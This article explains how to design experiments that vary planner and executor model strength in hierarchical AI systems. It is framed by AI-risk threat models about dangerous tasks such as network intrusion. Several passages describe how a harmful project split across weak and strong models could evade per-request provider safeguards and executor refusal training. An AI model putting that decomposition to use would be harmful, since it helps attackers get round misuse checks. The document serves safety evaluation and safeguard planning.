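# Planner strength versus executor strength: experiments on which role in a hierarchical AI system carries the difficulty of a dangerous task

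## Planners, executors and why it matters which one must be strong

In a hierarchical AI system, one AI model, the planner, splits a task into subtasks, hands them out to other models and revises the plan as results come in. Those other models, the executors, each carry out one subtask and report back. The models are usually large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with tools such as a search engine or a command line that let them act as well as write. Depending on the paper, the planner is also called the orchestrator, backbone, delegator or main agent, and an executor is also called a sub-agent, solver, worker or actor.

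Anyone who builds such a system has to choose a model for each role. Strong models cost more to run, so engineers want to know where a cheaper one is good enough. People who study AI risk want to know which role needs the strong model in a system that could carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. The answer affects who could assemble the system and which models need safeguards. Some experiments now vary the strength of each role separately, but nearly all of them use harmless tasks such as search and web navigation rather than tests of dangerous capabilities.

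### A search question, step by step

Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) built a search system with these two roles in *Think Big, Search Small*. One worked example in their planner's instructions is about Niulakita, a small Pacific island: which agreement did the country it belongs to commit to? Answering this takes two steps, because you need to know the country before you can look up the agreement.

Only the planner sees the full question. It asks an executor which country the island of Niulakita is in. The executor's context (the text available to a model while it works) starts with only this subquestion and its standing instructions. The executor searches a copy of Wikipedia, reads the passages it finds and reports a short answer, Tuvalu, with a line or two of evidence. The planner receives this report but not the passages. It then asks which agreement Tuvalu committed to, and an executor whose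 context does not mention Niulakita answers with the Majuro Declaration.

An executor decides when it has enough information for its own subquestion, but only the planner can issue the signal to stop the whole search, which Cai and colleagues limited to four rounds. A separate model then writes the final answer from the question, the subquestions and the reports. They kept the same answer writer in every two-role run so that differences in writing would not affect the comparison between the roles.

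Because the executor never sees the original question, it cannot detect when the planner requests the wrong information. Another question in the same study asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With a strong model as planner, the system looked up the earl's father, then the father's mother, and answered correctly. With a small model as planner, it looked up the earl's mother instead. The executor correctly returned Anne Livingstone, the planner requested her parents, and the system ended on the wrong woman even though every lookup was accurate. The researchers picked this case to illustrate their argument, so it shows how a planning error can lead to a wrong answer despite accurate execution, but not how often that happens.

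Problems can also arise when executors report back to the planner. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* gives the example of a software review in which the executor checking security finds a flaw in the login system that matters to another executor studying the program's overall design. The planner has to recognise the connection and pass the information on. Anthropic warns that after several such hand-offs, important details are often dropped or lost in summary.

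### Harness, capability level and proxy

The harness is the software around the models: the prompts, tools, memory, message format and budgets. Changing it can change a system's results even when the models stay the same. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product in which a lead agent writes a plan, creates executors that search in parallel, and decides from their findings whether to continue. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One executor studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The engineers improved the prompt so that the lead agent would give each executor an objective, an output format and clear boundaries.

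Memory is another part of the harness. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied which role had it in *PEAR*, a set of tests built from banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. A record of earlier steps helped a great deal when the planner had it but made little difference when the executor did. An experiment on the strength of the models therefore has to hold the harness fixed, or the software's effect will be mistaken for a model's.

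Capability level means how strong the model in a role is. Researchers determine it before the experiment by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model, a rough measure of its size), by the developer's own small and large tiers, or by a score on an independent test. If they instead called a planner strong because the system succeeded with it, the finding that strong planners bring success would be circular. Cai and colleagues used models of one family, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. "Weak" is relative to the range of models tested, and a model at the bottom of a recent range might have been near the top a few years earlier.

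A proxy is a safe, scorable test that stands in for a dangerous capability. Evaluators can't let an AI system attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they use exercises such as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on proxies to judge whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. OpenAI adds that some of these tests can help rule out a tier, but that passing them does not show that a model has reached it.

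### One very capable AI, or several weaker ones

A threat model is an account of who or what might cause harm, and how. Many threat models in AI safety centre on a single capable AI. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one way for a model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity is to find and develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, with tools but without human help. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps this wording, which concerns what one model can do, but it also treats any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because harnesses and methods of drawing out performance keep improving.

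European rules are similar. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, applies to providers of models with "systemic risk", not to AI systems. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and a small executor would fall far below that threshold. Companies that sign the code do agree, however, that their assessments should cover the surrounding system architecture and software, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

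In other threat models, weaker AIs can divide a dangerous task among themselves. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that most safety research assumes a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do. They think general ability might appear first in a "patchwork" of lesser agents with complementary skills. They add that this could happen suddenly if somebody introduced a smarter way of distributing tasks among existing agents. One better planner would then make many ordinary executors much more capable, though Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a patchwork with no central planner.

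*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a reason why a combination of models might be dangerous when its members are not. Some models are safe partly because they work in a narrow field, or because they lack long-term memory and planning, and a group can make up for these limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collectives of AGI agents, which might solve problems beyond any one member. These are arguments about what could happen, but the general worry has some experimental support. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that combinations of models enabled misuse that the individual models did not.

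### Four possible findings

Suppose a system passes some proxy when both roles have strong models. Researchers can then put a weak model into one role, or into both, and see whether the system still passes. Real results will be success rates rather than a simple pass or fail, but four patterns cover the main possibilities.

| Which role must be strong | Both strong | Strong planner, weak executors | Weak planner, strong executors | Both weak |
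|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the planner | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Only the executors | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Both | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Neither | passes | passes | passes | passes |

If only the planner must be strong, someone building the system needs access to just one strong model and can use small models that anyone can download and run privately as the executors. Safeguards then belong on the strongest models, whose providers would have to recognise requests to divide up and coordinate a harmful project. Training the executors to refuse would achieve less, because each sees only a fragment of the project, which may look innocent. But a skilled person could do the planning instead of a model, so restricting strong models would hold back novices more than experts.

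If only the executors must be strong, an attacker can run a weak planner on their own machine and have it direct strong models rented from a provider. The provider sees only the separate requests, many of which could pass for routine programming or research, so a safeguard that checks them one at a time may not block any of them. Providers would need to connect requests across a customer's whole history, or across several accounts. A strong specialist model that cannot plan well would also need safeguards, even though it would look harmless in a test that gave it the entire dangerous task.

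Current policy works best if both roles need strong models. Fewer people could build the system, and keeping strong models out of either role would stop them. Testing models one at a time would also miss less, because the system could not get its ability from weak models. Thresholds that describe a single model, like OpenAI's, fit this case best.

If neither the planner nor the executor must be strong, anyone with small models and a good harness could build the system, and safeguards on the most advanced models would not prevent it. Attention would have to shift to the harness, the supply of computing power and the defences of likely targets. An experiment with a harmless puzzle suggests how weak models might complete a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used relatively small models to complete a version of the Towers of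 Hanoi, in which a player moves disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. They gave each model a single move to work out and settled every move by a vote. But the researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result is evidence about executors and does not show whether a weak planner could have found that division.

The table leaves out a possible case in which a system passes with a strong model in either role and fails only when both models are weak. Safeguards on strong models would still matter then, provided they covered both planning and execution.

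### Why a score for the whole system is not enough

Evaluators who put their best model in both roles see only the "Both strong" column, which is the same for all four findings. A failure with weak models in both roles is only slightly more informative, because it rules out only one of the four: that neither role needs a strong model.

Researchers cannot tell which role needs the stronger model if they test only one pairing of different models. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as executors outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal research test. This is good evidence that the system as a whole was useful, but the comparison did not include a weaker lead agent or stronger executors, so the gain could have come from the planning, the searching, or the greater amount of work done. On a separate test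 of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write) alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about four times as many. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one role at a time and keep the budget and the rest of the harness fixed.

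### Removing a role and weakening it

An experiment that takes the planner away and measures how far the score falls when an executor does the whole task does not remove the need to plan. The executor then has to plan as well as search, in a single context that fills up with the question, its own notes and every retrieved passage.

Cai and colleagues ran both comparisons, scoring systems by exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with the reference answer word for word. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 20.24 working alone and 27.86 when it filled both roles. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner and the small model still as executor, the score was 39.18. Adding a weak planner thus raised the score by 7.62 points, and making that planner strong raised it by another 11.32. Comparing only the lone model with the strongest of these systems would show a gain of almost 19 points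 but hide that about two fifths of it came with the division into roles. Some of the 7.62 points may also come from the 32-billion-parameter answer writer, which wrote the final answers for the two-role systems but not for the lone model.

Researchers can remove the planner to test whether an attacker would gain anything by building a hierarchy, or weaken it to find out how good a planner the attacker would have to obtain. A system may need a planner but work adequately with a weak one. Removing the planner from such a system could cause a large drop in performance, which would wrongly suggest that strong planners are what needs guarding.

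An experiment can also fail to test the executor's strength, sometimes unintentionally. In a bypass, the planner does the task itself instead of delegating it. Cai and colleagues found that the planner answered 256 of 4,125 questions without sending out a single search. They excluded these questions because answering from memory doesn't test retrieval. Most of them, 182, came from a collection of simple one-step questions. Including all 256 would have made executors look less important than they were. A bypass could also happen on a hacking proxy if the harness gave a strong planner its own command line.

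## How to build and read an experiment that varies both roles

To separate the effects of the two roles, researchers need at least the four pairings of weak and strong models described above. They run all four on the same proxy with the same harness and record how often each succeeds. The table of success rates is called the grid, and each pairing is a cell.

Each cell has a two-letter name that gives the planner's level first and the executors' level second. SW is the success rate of a strong planner with weak executors, and WS is the rate of a weak planner with strong executors. WW is the rate when both roles are weak, and SS is the rate when both are strong.

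### Main effects and the interaction

The planner's main effect is the average gain from replacing the weak planner with the strong one. The grid contains two such gains, one with weak executors and one with strong executors:

planner's main effect = [(SW − WW) + (SS − WS)] / 2

The executor's main effect follows the same pattern:

executor's main effect = [(WS − WW) + (SS − SW)] / 2

The interaction is the difference between the planner's gain with strong executors and its gain with weak ones:

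interaction = (SS − WS) − (SW − WW)

Starting from the executor's gains instead gives the same number. The success rates below are invented to illustrate these figures, and the effects are in percentage points.

| Invented case | WW | SW | WS | SS | Planner's main effect | Executor's main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner-limited | 20% | 65% | 25% | 70% | 45 | 5 | 0 |
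| Executor-limited | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Both needed | 10% | 15% | 15% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Either is enough | 10% | 65% | 65% | 70% | 30 | 30 | −50 |

In the planner-limited case, a strong planner raises success from 20% to 65% with weak executors and from 25% to 70% with strong ones. The gain is 45 points both times, so the interaction is zero. Stronger executors add only 5 points with either planner.

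"Both needed" and "Either is enough" have identical main effects, but someone who could put a strong model in only one role would succeed 15% of the time in the first case and 65% of the time in the second. The interaction distinguishes the two cases, because it is positive when both roles need a strong model and negative when strength in one role can make up for weakness in the other. Anyone deciding where to put safeguards needs to know the interaction as well as the main effects.

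The planner's main effect minus the executor's is SW − WS, because WW and SS cancel. Which role matters more on average therefore depends only on the two mixed pairings. A researcher who can run only two cells and wants to compare the roles should run those.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the meaning of "main effect" in regression output depends on how researchers code the levels. Coding weak as −0.5 and strong as +0.5 gives the average defined above. Coding weak as 0 and strong as 1 gives the planner's effect with weak executors only, which in the "Both needed" case would be 5 points instead of 30.

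### Percentage points and log-odds

An interaction can appear or vanish when researchers measure success on a different scale. The usual alternative to percentage points is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Many statistical models use log-odds because, unlike a percentage, it has no upper or lower limit.

Suppose WW is 10%, SW and WS are both 40%, and SS is 80%. The strong planner adds 30 percentage points with weak executors and 40 with strong ones, so the interaction is 10 points. But it multiplies the odds of success by six in both cases, from 1/9 to 2/3 with weak executors and from 2/3 to 4 with strong ones. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so the interaction in log-odds is zero.

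An interaction can also appear in the odds but not in percentage points. If WW is 1%, SW 11%, WS 40% and SS 50%, the strong planner adds 10 points with either kind of executor, so the interaction in percentage points is zero. But the strong planner multiplies the odds by about 12 with weak executors and by only 1.5 with strong ones.

Neither scale is right for every purpose. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many attempts out of a hundred would succeed. But if an attacker can keep trying and the attempts are independent, raising the success rate from 1% to 11% reduces the expected number of attempts needed to succeed from 100 to about nine, while raising it from 40% to 50% reduces that number only from 2.5 to two. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results and publish all four success rates, so that readers can calculate results on the other scale. Changing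 the scale cannot remove a reversal, where a stronger planner helps with one executor and hurts with another.

Floor and ceiling effects cause a related problem. If a hacking proxy is so hard that three of the four pairings score zero, the grid will look like "Both needed" even if a strong planner took the system through four of the five stages. Partial credit for each stage would help show that progress.

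An experiment also cannot measure what a better model would add if the system already succeeds nearly every time. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) paired a model that answered mathematics questions with a critic that checked the answers. When the older, small model Claude 3 Haiku answered, replacing the critic Ministral 3 8B with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 raised accuracy from 69.28% to 89.66%. When Opus answered, accuracy was already 98.72% with the weak critic, leaving little to gain, and it was 97.24% with the strong one. The limited room for improvement may not be the whole explanation, because the stronger critic also made almost no difference when Ministral answered (86.52% against 86.47%), although accuracy could still have risen by more than 13 points.

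A short pilot run can show whether the tasks are too hard or too easy. If the cells' success rates fall between 20% and 80%, there is room for effects in both directions.

### How many runs the experiment needs

The interaction is harder to measure than a main effect because its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is twice as large. Suppose each cell has n independent runs and success is near 50%. Each success rate has a variance of 0.25/n and a standard error of 0.5/√n, the square root of the variance. The interaction adds and subtracts four such rates, so their variances add up to 1/n and its standard error is 1/√n. A main effect is half of a similar sum, so its standard error is 0.5/√n.

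Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* explains that the true effect must then be 2.8 times its standard error. If n is the number of runs per cell, a main effect of 10 points requires 2.8 × 0.5/√n = 0.10, so n = 196. An interaction of 10 points requires 2.8/√n = 0.10, so n = 784. Across all four cells, the experiment needs about 800 runs for the main effect and 3,200 for the interaction.

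The post's title also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample again, so the factor rises from four to 16, and an interaction of 5 points would take about 3,100 runs per cell. An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the main effect's sample, and one twice as large needs the same sample as the main effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* makes the same point about shape and recommends sample sizes for each of 12 types of interaction.

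Testing whether a dangerous task needs two strong models can take fairly few runs. If a system always fails unless both roles are strong, the interaction is exactly twice each main effect. The 50-point interaction in the "Both needed" case would take only about 30 runs per cell to detect. The experiment needs many more runs when the roles depend on each other only partly.

A small experiment can also give misleadingly large results. With about 200 runs per cell, a true interaction of 5 points has only a 10% chance of reaching significance. The estimate is significant only when random error pushes it far above the true value, so the significant estimates would average about 17 points.

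Researchers sometimes test the planner's effect separately for strong and weak executors instead of calculating the interaction, and this can lead them to conclude wrongly that strong planners help only strong executors. With 200 runs per cell, for example, a strong planner might add 12 points with strong executors, which is significant, and 7 points with weak executors, which is not. The observed gains differ by 5 points with a standard error of about 7, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the true gains differ.

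### The same tasks in every cell

Running the same tasks in all four cells reduces the number of runs, because some tasks are hard for every pairing and that shared difficulty cancels when researchers subtract one score from another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models A and B on n tasks:

variance of the paired difference = variance of the unpaired difference − 2 × Cov(A, B) / n

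Cov(A, B) is the covariance, which is large when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks. For a grid, researchers calculate the interaction separately on every task and take the average. If the scores of any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the variance halves, and the 200 and 800 runs per cell become 100 and 400. (Miller's own example with this correlation puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

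With a single pass-or-fail run of each task, the correlation is often lower because luck affects every run. Miller gives the example of tasks whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Differences between these tasks account for a third of the variance in single runs, and luck accounts for the rest. Even if exactly the same tasks were difficult for all four pairings, the correlation between cells would be one third, and the experiment would still need about 130 and 530 runs per cell. The software package *evalci* (2026) lets researchers include such a correlation when they plan a comparison of two models.

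Repeating each task reduces the part of the error that comes from luck. In the same example, running each task twice cuts the variance of a cell's average by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which tasks the researchers happened to choose. With 800 runs, researchers therefore learn more about other tasks by running 800 different tasks once each than by running 50 tasks 16 times each.

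Runs of the same task are not independent, and researchers who treat them as independent will underestimate the standard error. They can correct this by treating all runs of a task, or all tasks built from the same material, as one cluster. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The problem seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

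### A full grid or two sweeps

A full grid grows quickly as models are added. Hua and colleagues tried nine models as planner and the same nine as executor on a question-answering task, for 81 pairings with 199 questions each. The model calls cost only $51.90 in total, but a proxy task in which each attempt takes hours of computer use would cost much more.

A full grid also allows many comparisons, so some differences may look real by chance. The best two pairings in this grid scored 74.27% and 73.25%, but each score has a standard error of about three points, so their order is little evidence that the first is better. Researchers who search the whole grid for differences should correct for the number of comparisons, as *evalci* does by default across every pair of models.

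Hua and colleagues mainly wanted to find the best pairing cheaply. Their most effective search method, which drops poor pairings early, came close to the best accuracy and cut the cost by 62 to 76%. Dropping pairings early would be a mistake in an experiment on the roles themselves, because the formulas give poor pairings the same weight as good ones.

A smaller design varies one role at a time. Researchers pair one weak executor with every planner, then pair the strongest planner with every executor. With nine models this takes 17 pairings instead of 81, and it shows whether success rises gradually or jumps at some level of capability. But it never pairs a weak planner with a strong executor. The search study by Cai and colleagues has this gap.

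Suppose the two sweeps give 30% for WW, 60% for SW and 65% for SS. Strengthening the planner added 30 points, and then strengthening the executor added 5, so planning appears to matter six times as much. That would be correct if WS, the untested pairing of a weak planner with a strong executor, scored 35%. But if WS scored 60%, strengthening the executor would also add 30 points when the planner is weak, and both main effects would be 17.5 points. The executor would have looked unimportant only because the researchers tested it with a planner that was already strong. Testing WS, just one more pairing, would settle the question.

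### Shapley values and CapaBench

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide the credit. It averages the gain from adding a contributor over every order in which the contributors could join. With two roles, either the planner or the executor is upgraded first. The gain from upgrading the planner is SW − WW if it comes first and SS − WS if it comes second. The average of these two gains equals the planner's main effect.

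The Shapley values of the two roles always add up to the whole improvement, SS − WW, which makes them convenient for dividing credit. But they hide the interaction between the roles because they assign half of it to each. For example, "Both needed" and "Either is enough" both give 30 points to the planner and 30 to the executor.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the method to AI agents with four modules. A planning module breaks the instruction into steps, a reasoning module works out what to do next, an action module issues the command or answer, and a reflection module looks for mistakes. Their benchmark, CapaBench, starts with the small model Llama3-8B-Instruct in every module and substitutes a test model in all 16 possible combinations. Each module's Shapley value is the average gain from upgrading it, taken over the 24 orders in which the four modules could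 be upgraded.

The researchers tested nine models on more than 1,500 tasks. The results below, in percentage points, are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the largest gains on several of the tasks.

| Task | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Theorem proving | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 79.8 |
| Operating-system commands | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
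| Robot cooperation | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 | 83.8 |
| Online shopping | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 6.2 |

Planning received little credit on any of these tasks, while the credit for action ranged from 5.6 points in shopping to 66 in theorem proving. Yang and colleagues explain that proofs and calculations require precise steps, whereas an agent using a command line has to work out much of what it needs as it goes.

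CapaBench does not show that a hierarchical system can manage with a weak planner. Its planning module writes the plan at the start, and the reasoning module makes many of the later adjustments that a planner in a hierarchy would make. In the shopping task, the action module also receives the original instruction and may depart from the advice it gets if it is confident of a better choice. A strong action module can therefore rescue a poor plan in a way that an executor seeing only its own subtask cannot.

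Many of the smaller Shapley values may be noise. Yang and colleagues report no error ranges, and the shopping task had only 110 instances. If each instance were scored pass or fail and the runs were independent, a Shapley value for that task would have a standard error of two to three points. Most of the nine models' planning values in shopping would then be indistinguishable from zero.

Shapley values also depend on the model that fills the other modules. When Yang and colleagues replaced Llama3-8B-Instruct with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model for robot cooperation, all the values shifted. For reasoning, 91.67% of pairs of test models kept the same order, compared with 72.22% for planning. Random reordering would preserve about half. A Shapley value therefore describes an upgrade from a particular starting point, as do the main effects in a 2×2 grid.

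Averages can also hide the effect of a single upgrade. On the algebra problems, upgrading only the planning module to Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the score from 21.6% to 18.4%, although planning's average contribution to mathematics was positive. The drop is small enough to be chance, but an attacker who could upgrade only one module would care about the effect of that upgrade, not the average over 24 upgrade orders.

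The order of upgrading makes no difference if the contributions add up. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds such a case, in which three agents solve separate parts of a medical problem and the software combines their outputs afterwards. A planner and its executors are not independent, because the planner's output is the executor's task. Researchers who publish Shapley values for a hierarchy should also publish the results for the individual cells.

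### What to hold fixed

Even a complete grid can lead to the wrong conclusion if something else changes along with the models. The most obvious risk is that the planner also writes the final answer. A stronger planner may then score higher because it writes better or already knows the answer, not because it divided the task better. Using the same model to write every final answer, as in the search study, avoids this. Cai and colleagues chose a mid-sized model, partly because a frontier model might have seen the test questions in training. They also withheld the planner's reasoning from it and separately checked how well it could answer without search results.

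Budgets should also be equal, but they can be measured in turns, text or money. Cai and colleagues limited each executor to three turns. A cap on turns still allows one model to write far more text per turn than another. A cap on money would give a cheap model more attempts, which is realistic for an attacker but mixes the model's ability with its price. Researchers should state which resource they equalised and report how much of the others each cell used.

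The planner needs limits on what it may do itself, to keep it from bypassing the executor. The simplest approach is to give it only one tool, which sends out subtasks, and to record how often the planner uses it. If researchers exclude tasks that a planner answered directly, they should exclude the same tasks from every cell so that all cells keep the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

Researchers can separate the roles further by freezing the plan, which means recording a planner's instructions once and replaying them to several executors. Any difference in the results must then come from the executors. The software of Hua and colleagues similarly reuses a stored reply when two pairings send the same planner an identical request, though it does this to save money. A planner whose plan is completely frozen cannot react to a failed subtask. If it is good at repairing its executors' mistakes,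 it would get no credit for that, so researchers need ordinary runs as well.

Experimenters can also write a correct plan themselves, called an oracle plan, so that any remaining failures are failures of execution. If weak executors succeed with the oracle plan but fail with a weak planner's plan, planning was the obstacle. If they fail with both, the result is ambiguous, because a plan detailed enough for a strong executor may leave too much for a weak one to work out. Experimenters should therefore try oracle plans at more than one level of detail.

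Capability levels set by an independent test depend on which test is used. Hua and colleagues also ran their nine models one at a time on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on BFCL, a test of using software tools over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74.75% on GPQA and Qwen3 Next 80B scored 51.01%, but both scored 70% on BFCL. Qwen3 Next would therefore be classed as a much weaker executor than Opus based on GPQA, but as its equal based on BFCL. It makes sense to use a reasoning test for planners and a tool-use test for executors, and to check whether the conclusion holds when the tests are swapped.

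Finally, researchers can check the experiment with a comparison whose answer they know. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. In a grid, researchers would enter one model in the same role under two names. If the analysis finds a significant difference between the two entries more often than expected by chance, its error estimates are too small.

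### When is a difficulty irreducible?

A gap between weak and strong executors in a grid may depend on the conditions of the experiment, so it does not show that the task needs a strong executor. The gap might close if the weak model were trained further or allowed several tries, or if the planner divided the work into smaller pieces. Irreducible difficulty is the part of the gap that remains after all of these changes, however strong the planner is.

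Nobody can test every possible method, so a measurable version has to name its limits. To test the executor role, researchers would decide four things in advance: the strongest planner available to them, a list of methods for helping the weak executor, a budget for those methods, and the smallest gap that would matter in practice, for example 5 points. They would then calculate:

remaining gap = SS − the best success rate of the strong planner with a weak executor after help

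SS here is the rate of the strong pairing without extra help, since the experiment tests whether a weak model can reach that level. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap lies above 5 points, the difficulty is irreducible by these methods at this budget. If the whole interval lies below 5 points, the weak executor is good enough. If the interval includes 5 points, the experiment is too small to distinguish these cases. Fixing the margin beforehand matters because a gap can be non-significant only because there were too few runs.

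Experimenters can do the same calculation for the planner by pairing a weak planner with the strongest executors. The planner has to find any finer division of the task by itself, because supplying one would give it part of an oracle plan.

Some kinds of help can reintroduce a strong model without researchers noticing. Retries are useful only if something can recognise a success, and if a strong model does the checking, the system still depends on it. Training on a strong model's recorded work also depends on a strong model, but earlier, because somebody needed access to it to produce the recordings. Researchers should also rerun the most successful method on fresh tasks, since the best of several results is usually partly luck.

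In the search study, Cai and colleagues paired the same strong planner with two executors. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 39.18% exact matches and a frontier model scored 41.77%, a gap of 2.59 points. After they trained the small model on selected examples, many of them from a stronger model, it scored 41.81%, and the gap became −0.04 points. With 3,869 questions per cell, the uncertainty in that gap is at most about 2.2 points either way, so the small executor passes a test that allows a gap of up to 5 points. This is an easy case, because the small executor would have passed before training too.

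Any finding that a weak model still falls short after every method on the list is provisional, because somebody may later find a better method or put more resources into an existing one. The measured gap is therefore an upper limit on the part that no method can close, and further work can only lower that limit.

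## The view that planning holds the difficulty

Cai and colleagues concluded from their search study that planning is the hard part of a divided task. They argue that even perfect execution cannot make up for a badly flawed plan, because the executors will have done the wrong work. An executor's mistake usually spoils only one subtask, and the planner may notice that the report looks wrong and ask again.

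The search for the Earl of Eglinton's paternal grandmother failed in this way. A stronger executor would not have helped, because the planner would have sent it the same wrong question, about the earl's mother.

A good plan also leaves the executor only small jobs. In the search study, the planner is told that each subquestion should usually cover one entity and one fact, and that it has to make comparisons itself. If the user asks whether the rivers Turkey Ridge Creek and Diamond Brook are in the same country, the planner has to ask about each river separately. An executor that receives "Which country is Diamond Brook located in?" only needs to find a suitable passage and copy the answer from it.

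There is some evidence that software can help with execution more easily than with planning. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), models chose one of four ways of planning a task, and a fixed program then passed the task to an executor built for that choice. This closed much of the gap between the models' stated plans and their actions. But the models did not reliably choose the most effective way of planning, which differed between a set of household tasks and a set of software repairs.

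The argument is weaker for long tasks. If a task has ten subtasks and an executor completes each one 95% of the time, all ten succeed only 60% of the time. A second attempt at each failed subtask would raise this to more than 97%, but the planner has to notice the failures first. The harness matters too, because an executor that could see the user's question might have objected that the earl's mother was the wrong person to look up. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found that execution was the main obstacle on live websites, even when agents had plans based on human annotations.

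### Two sweeps through the same search system

Cai and colleagues varied the planner and the executor one at a time and kept Qwen3-32B in the third role, writing the final answers. Their 3,869 questions came from five collections. 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue each supplied more than 960 multi-step questions, which need several facts to answer, and Bamboogle supplied another 109. PopQA supplied 818 simple questions about single facts. The researchers ran every question four times with each pairing and averaged the results.

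The scores below are percentages of exact matches. In the middle column, the executor is always the 1.7-billion-parameter (1.7B) model, and in the right column, the planner is always DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model in the role that varies | As planner, with the 1.7B executor | As executor, with the DeepSeek planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 | 39.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.04 | 40.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.59 | 41.04 |
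| Qwen3-14B | 32.26 | 40.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.94 | 40.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.18 | 41.77 |

Strengthening the planner added 11.32 points, more than four times the 2.59 points gained by strengthening the executor. The score rose with each stronger planner, but the 14B and 32B executors did slightly worse than the 8B one.

The gains from using larger planners were uneven, however. Almost half of the improvement, 5.24 points, came from the last step, which replaced Qwen3-32B with a much larger model from a different developer. Moving from a 1.7B planner to a 4B one added only 0.18 points, and it lowered the score from 41.50 to 39.98 on the study's other measure, in which a language model judges whether an answer has the right meaning.

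The judge's scores for each collection fit the planning view well. Over the whole sweep, a stronger planner added between 17 and 20 points on each of the three large multi-step collections but only about 7 on PopQA, whose questions require little planning. Other systems may behave differently even on the same questions, since Hua and colleagues' grid on HotpotQA gave the opposite result.

### The missing pairing

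The two sweeps share the pairing of the DeepSeek planner with the 1.7B executor, so together they provide three corners of a grid: WW is 27.86, SW is 39.18 and SS is 41.77. Cai and colleagues never ran WS, the 1.7B planner with DeepSeek as executor. Strengthening both roles added 13.91 points in total, and the way this gain divides between them depends on the missing number. Each role's Shapley value, which for two roles is the same as its main effect, is:

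planner's share = [(39.18 − 27.86) + (41.77 − WS)] / 2 = (53.09 − WS) / 2

executor's share = [(WS − 27.86) + (41.77 − 39.18)] / 2 = (WS − 25.27) / 2

Every extra point in WS therefore moves half a point of credit from the planner to the executor. The table shows the shares, rounded to one decimal place, for five possible results.

| If WS were | A strong executor would add, with the weak planner | Planner's share | Executor's share |
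|---|---|---|---|
| 27.86 | 0 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 30.45 | 2.59, as with the strong planner | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| 35.00 | 7.14 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| 39.18 | 11.32 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 41.77 | 13.91 | 5.7 | 8.3 |

The reported ratio of more than four to one is correct only if the executor helps a weak planner exactly as much as it helps a strong one. The executor would matter more than the planner only if it added over 11.32 points to a system with the 1.7B planner.

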